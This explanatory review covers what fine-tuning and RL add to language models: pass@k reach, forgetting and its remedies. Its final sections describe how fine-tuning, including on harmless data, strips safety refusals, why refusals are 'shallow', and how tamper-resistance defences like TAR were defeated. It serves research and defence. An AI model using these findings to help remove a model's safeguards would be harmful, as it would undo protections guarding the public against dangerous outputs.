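The best-known source of this view is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompt-response pairs. They took most of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote the rest themselves, and used no preference tuning or RL. Human judges rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. The researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

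The argument that fine-tuning only selects among behaviours a model already has rests on two premises. The first is that abilities come from pretraining, which is hard to dispute for LIMA, since 1,000 answers can't teach a model chemistry or French. The second is that a little data is enough to change a model's style, and the evidence for that is also good. When LIMA's developers added 30 example conversations, the share of excellent replies in longer chats rose from 45 to 76 percent.

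LIMA's results don't show that fine-tuning in general changes only style. Even if a small dataset changes only style, 9 million examples or a long RL run might teach something new. The judges also compared ordinary chat answers, where tone and layout count for a lot, so they could easily have missed an ability that LIMA lacked.

Saying that fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already had only means something if the number of attempts is limited. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so strictly speaking every model can already write every possible text, but a model that needs a billion attempts to answer a question correctly doesn't have the ability in any useful sense. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore count a question as accessible to a model only if its chance of a correct answer is above some threshold.

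### Measuring reach with pass@k

Researchers test the elicitation view mainly on RL for reasoning problems because its gains are so large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement on AIME may reflect a new ability, or the base model might have solved the same problems with more attempts.

Researchers check this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

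pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, pass@1 is 1 percent and pass@256 is 92 percent. In practice, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then compute the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A model can improve at small k and get worse at large k. Suppose a test has two problems:

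| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 0.90 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model more than seven times as accurate on a single attempt, but problem B is now out of reach.

Random guessing can also produce a high pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@256 of 23 percent and a pass@1024 of 64 percent.

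### When base models overtake RL-trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points on the Minerva mathematics test. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

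Guessing doesn't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and for 24 of 25 problems at least one answer had valid reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. They conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write. With distillation, however, a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k. That makes sense, because a teacher's text can contain steps that the student would almost never have written.

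*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that RL fixed a 1.5B model's failures on 29 school mathematics problems, all of which the base model could solve within 64 attempts. These were easy cases, though, since the base model already succeeded on 23.5 percent of single attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, but in a larger run the base and RL models were level at pass@256. They then had the base model write the answers, replacing its next token with the RL model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35 percent on its own.

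RL apparently taught the model which choice to make at particular points, not just some verbal habits. The RL model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points lowered its accuracy to 4.5 percent. Making the base model's likely answers even likelier, without any training, brought no consistent gain on AIME either. The mixed decoder also solved 67.5 percent of the problems at k = 256, compared with 61.4 percent for the RL model, so better choices don't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

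### Why RL loses rare solutions

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the loss with the formula for pass@k. Its slope with respect to p, k(1 − p)^(k−1), shows how much a small increase in p adds. For k = 256, the slope is 256 at p = 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Developers often sample eight answers per problem. If even one is correct, the estimated p is at least 1/8, and raising it further adds almost nothing to pass@256. Training still concentrates probability on the solutions it has found, making other solutions less likely.

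In one experiment, researchers trained a 7B model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between passes 5 and 20, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore came after pass@1 had nearly stopped improving, and stopping earlier would have avoided it.

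A model can also gain the ability to solve some problems while the total number it can solve falls. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RL, although more problems went the other way. Part of this is luck, because a problem that a model solves on average once in 300 attempts has a 43 percent chance of no success in 256. A second experiment is more convincing because Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 still rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The model had no correct answers to reinforce, and standard GRPO learns nothing from such problems, so the team used a version that still makes the wrong answers less likely.

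### Longer runs and larger models

Nvidia researchers argued in *ProRL* (2025) that RL had looked limited because most runs were too short. They trained a 1.5B model, already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

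Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, compared the models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Chance would produce some gains and losses even between two runs of the same model, but in about equal numbers, so it can't explain this imbalance.

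The results also varied a lot by task. The first version of ProRL kept its lead over the original model on three types of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts. On one graph-colouring task, it answered 96 percent of questions at the first attempt, against 12 percent for the original, but both reached 100 percent at 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28 percent to the original's 4 percent at one attempt, but 30 percent to the original's 40 percent at 1,024. So long RL runs can enable a model to solve problems that the original could not, but in this case the losses were more than three times as large as the gains.

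Some of the narrowing comes from sampling too few answers. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that ProRL's progress stalled after about 3,000 steps. When they continued the run with 512 answers per prompt instead of 16, the model's mathematics scores started to rise again, whereas continuing with 16 made them worse. A correct answer with a probability of 1 percent has an 85 percent chance of being missing from 16 samples, but only a 0.6 percent chance of being missing from 512. An answer that doesn't appear can become even less likely as others gain probability.

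The largest public test is *Ring-Zero*, in which Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a base model with 1 trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The model reached 89.1 percent on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way reached 71.7 percent after 5,200.

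This is evidence that RL can extend the reach of a very large model, but some of the early rise may come from learning the answer format. The reward required markers around the reasoning and the answer, which a base model has to learn to use. In the 1.5B experiment from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, formatting changed first and reasoning improved more slowly. Tang and colleagues themselves believe that pretraining sets a firm upper limit, and that RL can't supply mathematical concepts missing from the pretraining data.

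### Combining old skills into new ones

RL can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before, even if it only improves steps the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 44,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the model solves the problem about once in 5 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view, that RL builds new abilities out of simpler tasks the model can already solve.

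Experiments disagree on whether a model fine-tuned to get each step right also learns which steps to combine. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each one above 69 percent, but the models nearly always failed on problems that required two of the skills together.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) got better results with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. After RL on puzzles with three and four numbers, a 7B model solved 75 percent of five-number puzzles and 45 percent of six-number ones within 32 attempts. The researchers also removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C or an extension of it, and a 1.5B model still learned to use those patterns. The base model could write such expressions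 but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

Whether the model has seen any combinations of skills before RL may explain much of the disagreement. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems during SFT learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the individual skills but had seen no combinations didn't improve at all. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast for chains of four operations on strings of text. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3 percent. SFT on combined examples reached about 40 percent, and RL after that reached about 50 percent with half the training tokens.

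Larger models may already have learned enough combinations in pretraining. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. RL on these pairs, instead of on single problems, raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 percent for a 4B model and from 58 to 78 percent for a 30B model.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* provides the most controlled evidence, because all of its training data was made for the study. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the range used in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. The models had only 100 million parameters,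 but the result agrees with most of the other results. It also explains why tests on familiar mathematics tend to show that RL doesn't help models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

The two sides now disagree more about terminology than about what happens. RL can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve in practice before, if it already has the component skills and occasionally succeeds at something similar. On material that pretraining covered well, ordinary RL mostly makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, and it loses some rare ones. None of these experiments shows RL creating an ability when the model lacked the component skills. It is still unclear how far RL can extend a model's abilities by combining skills, since most of the experiments used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters.

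### New facts and new languages

A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthplace, by combining skills. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach it the fact directly, but this has a side effect.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which factual questions one of Google's PaLM 2 models could already answer. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. Stopping training early prevented most of the damage, because by then the model had fitted mainly the facts it already knew.

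A likely explanation is that SFT on unfamiliar facts unintentionally trains the model to answer confidently even when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and that this habit extends beyond the facts in the training data. The model's existing knowledge supports the correct answer about an unfamiliar fact no better than a made-up one, but training rewards a confident answer anyway. This supports part of the LIMA argument, since SFT on small datasets works best when it draws on what the model already knows.

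Continued pretraining can add facts, but it takes far more text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens. Training on the texts themselves didn't help. The researchers then had another model write 455 million tokens, about 350 for every original one, on the people, places and ideas in the texts and how they were related. Training on this material raised Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the texts, answered without access to them, from about 39 to 56 percent. Apparently, the model had to be trained on each fact in many different forms to learn it.

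If the pretraining data included a lot of text in a language, a small SFT dataset can be enough to make the model answer in it. Otherwise the model has to learn the vocabulary and grammar from a large body of text, such as the 50 billion tokens used to adapt Gemma 3 to Arabic. Training of this kind clearly does more than elicit what the model already knows, and so does Composer's continued pretraining on code. The LIMA hypothesis is therefore a reasonable description of small SFT runs but not of fine-tuning in general.

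### Evidence from inside the model

Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem to disappear when it is still there. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models trained on artificial tasks, such as counting a certain letter, so that they knew exactly what each model had learned. After fine-tuning on a different task, the old ability often no longer showed in the output. But they could still find it inside the network, and with a little further training the model regained it much faster than a model without it could have learned it.

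They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly added a thin "wrapper" over the old abilities. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) summarizes this work as showing that the wrapper is usually in a small part of the network and easy to remove. Small models trained on artificial tasks may not be typical, and a large learning rate or a long run can do deeper damage. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that an ability is gone.

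Nuti and colleagues developed a way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response from a full-size model. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector. At every layer of the fine-tuned model, their method also runs the original model's version of that layer on the same input. The original layer's output is the pretraining component, and the fine-tuned layer's output minus the original's is the fine-tuning component.

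To get one number, the method adds up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt and compares the lengths of the two totals:

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

Here F is the total fine-tuning component and P is the total pretraining component. If F has length 1 and P has length 9, TuCo is 0.1. TuCo was much lower for ordinary web text than for chat prompts, as expected if fine-tuning mostly affects how a model behaves in conversation.

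Making the fine-tuning component, F, 25 percent larger in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 percent, and adjusting its size improved scores on some knowledge tests by up to 5 percent. TuCo can't distinguish abilities that fine-tuning added from those it brought out, because F contains every change to the layer's output. A small F may still have a large effect. In the AIME experiment, changing 4 percent of the tokens nearly doubled the base model's accuracy.

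### How to measure and predict forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of abilities or behaviour that a model had before fine-tuning. Researchers usually measure it by running the same tests before and after fine-tuning, on tasks unrelated to the new training data. An average score can hide some of the loss. Wu and colleagues found that an RL-trained 7B model and its original each solved 12 questions on one reasoning test, but only 10 were the same. Comparing results question by question shows such changes, and making many attempts at each one shows whether an answer has become rare or has practically vanished.

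Developers can't test every ability a model had before fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal propose using the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models as a simple warning sign of forgetting. It is measured on prompts from the new task, so it requires none of the old data. They trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using both SFT and RL with many settings. The RL models had forgotten less than SFT models that did equally well on the new task. The KL divergence explained about 71 percent of the variation in forgetting, and 96 percent in a much simpler experiment with images.

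The arithmetic question from earlier shows why RL tends to stay closer to the original model. Suppose that model answers "17 × 24 = 408." with a probability of 0.4, "It is 408." with a probability of 0.1, and is wrong the rest of the time. RL that rewards only correctness can double the probabilities of both correct answers, to 0.8 and 0.2, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. SFT on "It is 408." pushes the probability of that one answer towards 1, for a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3. Both models are now always right, but SFT has also changed the wording, which wasn't needed for correctness.

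In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the original model would have given. So forgetting seems to depend more on the distance from the original model than on the algorithm. This fits the earlier finding that SFT on a model's own correct answers changes few of its weights.

A model that forgets little on unrelated tests can still lose rare solutions on the task it trains for. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7B mathematics model on the same dataset with SFT and with RL. Given 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the original model on all six tests, while the RL model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the RL model scored 41 percent with one attempt, compared with 36 percent for SFT, but 55 percent with 256 attempts, compared with 67 percent for SFT. A developer checking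 for forgetting therefore needs to test the model on other subjects and also on its own subject with many attempts per problem.

### Ways to reduce forgetting

The simplest ways to reduce forgetting are a lower learning rate and a shorter run. LoRA also helps. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using Llama 2 models and up to 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned less of the new subject but kept more of the model's earlier skills in common-sense reasoning and science questions. It also preserved those skills better than standard methods such as weight decay. On small datasets, LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning, so this trade-off may be slight.

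How easily a model forgets also depends on how long it was pretrained. Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been the better base model. Adding random noise to the weights also hurt later checkpoints more, which suggests that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change to its weights.

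That OLMo model was pretrained on about 2,500 tokens per parameter and K2-Horizon's 7B model on about 2,400, so the effect could matter for small models now in use. Large models usually have far fewer tokens per parameter, but the evidence comes mostly from small models, and the ratio may not determine when the problem starts.

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) continued training a 405-million-parameter English model on German text. With 25 percent English text and a suitable learning rate, it did about as well overall as a model trained from scratch on both languages. When the new data was also English, 5 percent old data was enough. OpenAI used the same idea when it added pretraining text to InstructGPT's RL stage.

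Replay requires extra computation, because old tokens take up space in each batch. If a share r of the tokens is old, training on the same amount of new text takes 1/(1 − r) times as many tokens. That is 5 percent more at r = 0.05, 33 percent more at 0.25, and 67 percent more at 0.4, the share of English in the Arabic version of Gemma. For many developers, getting the old data is the harder problem, because most companies that release a model's weights don't release its training text. These developers have to use similar public text or text generated by the original model, and neither is certain to cover everything the model learned.

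## How fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It uses the same SFT, preference tuning and RL as the rest of post-training, so it is also a weight update, made late in training. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison usually still has the relevant chemistry in its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has, similar to the wrapper Jain and colleagues found in small models.

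An ordinary fine-tuning run has no term in its loss that preserves the safety update. If the new data are customer emails, the loss is the same whether the model would refuse a request for a poison or answer it, so if training happens to weaken the refusal, no gradient restores it.

Small fine-tuning runs rarely destroy a model's French, but its refusals are more vulnerable because even harmless training data often make them less likely. Almost every SFT dataset pairs requests with answers that comply. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98 percent of the time and with something helpful the other 2 percent. The scores for the two openings then differ by ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. Training on helpful answers also raises the score of helpful openings after other prompts, to the extent that their final vectors resemble those in the batch. Raising the helpful score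 by 3.9 relative to the refusal score makes the two openings equally likely, and raising it by 6 cuts the probability of a refusal to 11 percent.

### The 2023 experiments

Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University is the first author of three of the main papers on this problem. For the earliest, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

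A small set of openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8 to 91.8 percent, which isn't very surprising, since the examples taught the model to do this. The more important result is that harmless data also raised the rate. One pass over a popular public collection of general instructions raised it from 5.5 to 31.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent in Llama. A second collection had a slightly smaller effect on both models, and training Llama to answer questions about images raised its rate from 0 to 18.8 percent.

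After fine-tuning on any of the harmless datasets, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. The original safety data may have covered those topics less well. A developer who checks a fine-tuned model with a few obvious questions about weapons could miss most of the loss in safety.

### Which data and settings do the most damage

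Fine-tuning on openly harmful data weakens safety training by far the most. The effect of harmless data depends heavily on the model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on several tasks and tested them with the same 330 instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
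|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Openly harmful examples | 88.9 | 81.6 |

Gemma's safety hardly changed on any of the three harmless tasks, while Llama lost much of its safety on two. *DataShield* (2026) reports a similar difference between newer models. Fine-tuning on one of the instruction datasets from the 2023 experiments caused no obvious drop in safety in Llama 3 but a severe one in Qwen2.5.

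Fine-tuning on mathematics can substantially weaken refusals, even though the results in the table might make it look safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found this after LoRA fine-tuning of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same school mathematics problems, although the drop was smaller than with harmful data. Developers therefore can't infer from a dataset's topic, or from a test of another model, that their model will still refuse harmful requests.

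In the 2023 experiments, higher learning rates and smaller batches also generally led to more harmful replies, probably because they moved the weights further. More passes over the data didn't always increase harmful replies, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful questions.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data. For each pairing of model and tampering method, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. The limit matters because a model can comply with every request and still be useless. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B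 scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 percent.

Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on whether a reply complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious methods and 0.35 across the harmless ones. The 0.35 is closer to a bad case than a typical one, because it comes from a search for the settings that did the most harm. Harmful fine-tuning also worked on larger models in a smaller follow-up, raising a 32B Qwen model's score to 0.86 and a 70B Llama model's to 0.93.

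Little of the safety training survives in these models, as a comparison with base models shows. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models scored higher than the base models because they refused about as often and gave better answers when they complied.

### The first few tokens of a response

The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues offers the best-known explanation of why refusals disappear so quickly. It argues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response, which the paper calls shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful response h to a prompt x is

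π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a response very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. If the first token has a probability of 0.001 and the rest of the response, given that token, has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of 0.0005. Raising the first token's probability to 0.6 raises the whole response's probability to 0.3, even though the probability of the rest hasn't changed.

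The safety-trained model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When researchers made base models, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent in the Llama base model and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent in the Gemma base model. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and base models have already learned this pattern from pretraining. But when a reply already contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models could continue it more than half the time.

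The training methods would explain why safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Nobody writes SFT examples in which the assistant starts to give bomb-making instructions and then apologizes. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples the later tokens of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes them. Later fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's predictions for the opening tokens first, because the safety-trained model gives those tokens very low probabilities, which makes their loss and gradient the largest. In one run, a few updates raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

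The most convincing evidence is an experiment in which the researchers protected the early tokens. They multiplied the gradient of each token by

w = 2σ(β ln [π₀ / π])

where π₀ is the token's probability under the safety-trained model and π its current probability. The factor w starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it used to be. For a token whose probability has tripled, w is 0.2 with β = 2 and 0.95 with β = 0.1. The researchers used β = 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for all the others. With this loss, harmful examples raised Llama's rate to only 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent in ordinary SFT, and conversation summaries raised it to 3.2 percent instead of 23.4. The model learned to summarize almost as well as before, though its accuracy in mathematics was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7.

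This explanation is probably incomplete. The researchers also found that the safety-trained and base models differ most, in KL divergence, over the first few tokens of harmful answers, but this could have other causes. The comparison covers all of post-training, which changes how a model opens any reply, and any model can predict later tokens more easily once an answer is under way. The explanation also doesn't account for the difference between Llama and Gemma. Both relied on stock refusal openings, but harmless data barely affected Gemma.

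Deeper safety training helped less than the explanation suggests. The researchers trained Llama on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Before this training, the model continued 42 to 57 percent of harmful beginnings; afterwards, it continued 3 to 5 percent. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also did less damage, but fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the model's refusals. But this was only a short extra run on a finished model, so safety training that worked this way from the start might hold up better.

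Later work also suggests that safety training is shallow more in what the model writes than in what it represents. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. The model's internal state at those tokens differed clearly between harmful and harmless replies, and the difference became clearer further into the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts the finding about first tokens but keeps the safety decision near the start. Its model writes a short assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer, so the decision no longer depends on a stock phrase.

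### Safety examples and limits on movement

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data, so that the loss also penalizes the model for failing to refuse. In the 2023 experiments, adding 250 safety examples to the general instructions lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1 percent, so the benefit had levelled off with the rate still far above the original model's 5.5 percent. Qi and colleagues point out that the original safety training also used reinforcement learning, while the remedy used only supervised fine-tuning.

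Removing risky examples has similar limits. *DataShield* ranks harmless examples by how likely they are to weaken safety and drops the top fifth. This lowered the rate of harmful replies, but some models remained much less safe than before fine-tuning.

Methods that limit how much fine-tuning changes the model have done better in their developers' own tests. One is the loss that protects early tokens. Another, *RefusalGuard*, restricts changes to the internal structure that produces refusals. When models were trained on mathematics, it preserved far more of their safety than ordinary LoRA did, and their mathematics scores were competitive. Such methods suit a company that wants to adapt a model without weakening its safety training, but they can't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, because that person can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

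### Training meant to resist tampering

Developers of open-weight models want safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, which first scrambles the model's internal representations of text about weapons. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. The paper reported that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and described it as the first method to withstand the paper's tests.

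That claim didn't hold up. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the original code to repeat three of the original attacks on TAR, running each five times with different random seeds. TAR had lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. In the most successful run of each attack, fine-tuning raised accuracy back above 60 percent, close to that of the undefended model. RepNoise, a related method, also failed in some runs once the researchers shuffled the training data. Attackers can repeat a run as often as they like, so a defence has to hold in every run.

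TAR also badly damaged the model, which evidently accounts for some of the apparent safety. The model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and it often wrote nonsense in reply to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" It even complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects.

Hossain and colleagues got similar results when they implemented seven defences on three 8B models. Four of the defences changed the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two models with post-training. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still left their harmfulness scores at 0.70 or above. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Against a much weaker attack, a short fine-tuning run on mostly harmless data, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one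 model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences like this may be useful against accidents and half-hearted attempts.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that papers on new defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other researchers test these defences, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

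### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern biological threats. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, while a milder version used a classifier to keep some of them in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training computation, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

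The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them on about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

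This is the most durable protection in any of these experiments, but the 10,000-step attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the attack cost about $200 and points out that nobody has rigorously studied how the cost grows with model size. Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the GPUs, though Casper and colleagues consider that an open question too.

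Filtered models can also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer, such as a web search might return. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

Filtering also does not preserve refusals. It removes knowledge, so after fine-tuning, a filtered model may still agree to every request but answer some of them badly. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best for whole fields of science and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. It is also hard to apply to computer security, where attackers and defenders need similar knowledge. Its effectiveness also depends on the details of the filter, and OpenAI's filtering for its open-weight gpt-oss models proved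 ineffective.

Researchers are now trying to make the filters more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. It argues that a developer could later train useful material back in at reasonable cost, while an adversary would still find this expensive. *DETER* (2026) adds training against a topic during pretraining. In models with 113 million parameters, this made medical knowledge harder to learn later, and combining it with document filtering did less harm to the model's general predictions. The filtering and the added training both depend on a classifier, so any document it misses stays in the ordinary training data.

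### Hosted services and open weights

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can use all of these remedies and can also check the data before training and the model afterwards. In 2023 these checks were weak. OpenAI's service accepted all the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. General-purpose moderation tools flagged between 4 and 27 percent of the prompts or answers, while a GPT-4 judge flagged them all. But the judge passed a small dataset that contained nothing openly harmful, and fine-tuning on that dataset still removed most refusals. Screening is also unlikely to catch ordinary instruction data that happen to weaken safety.

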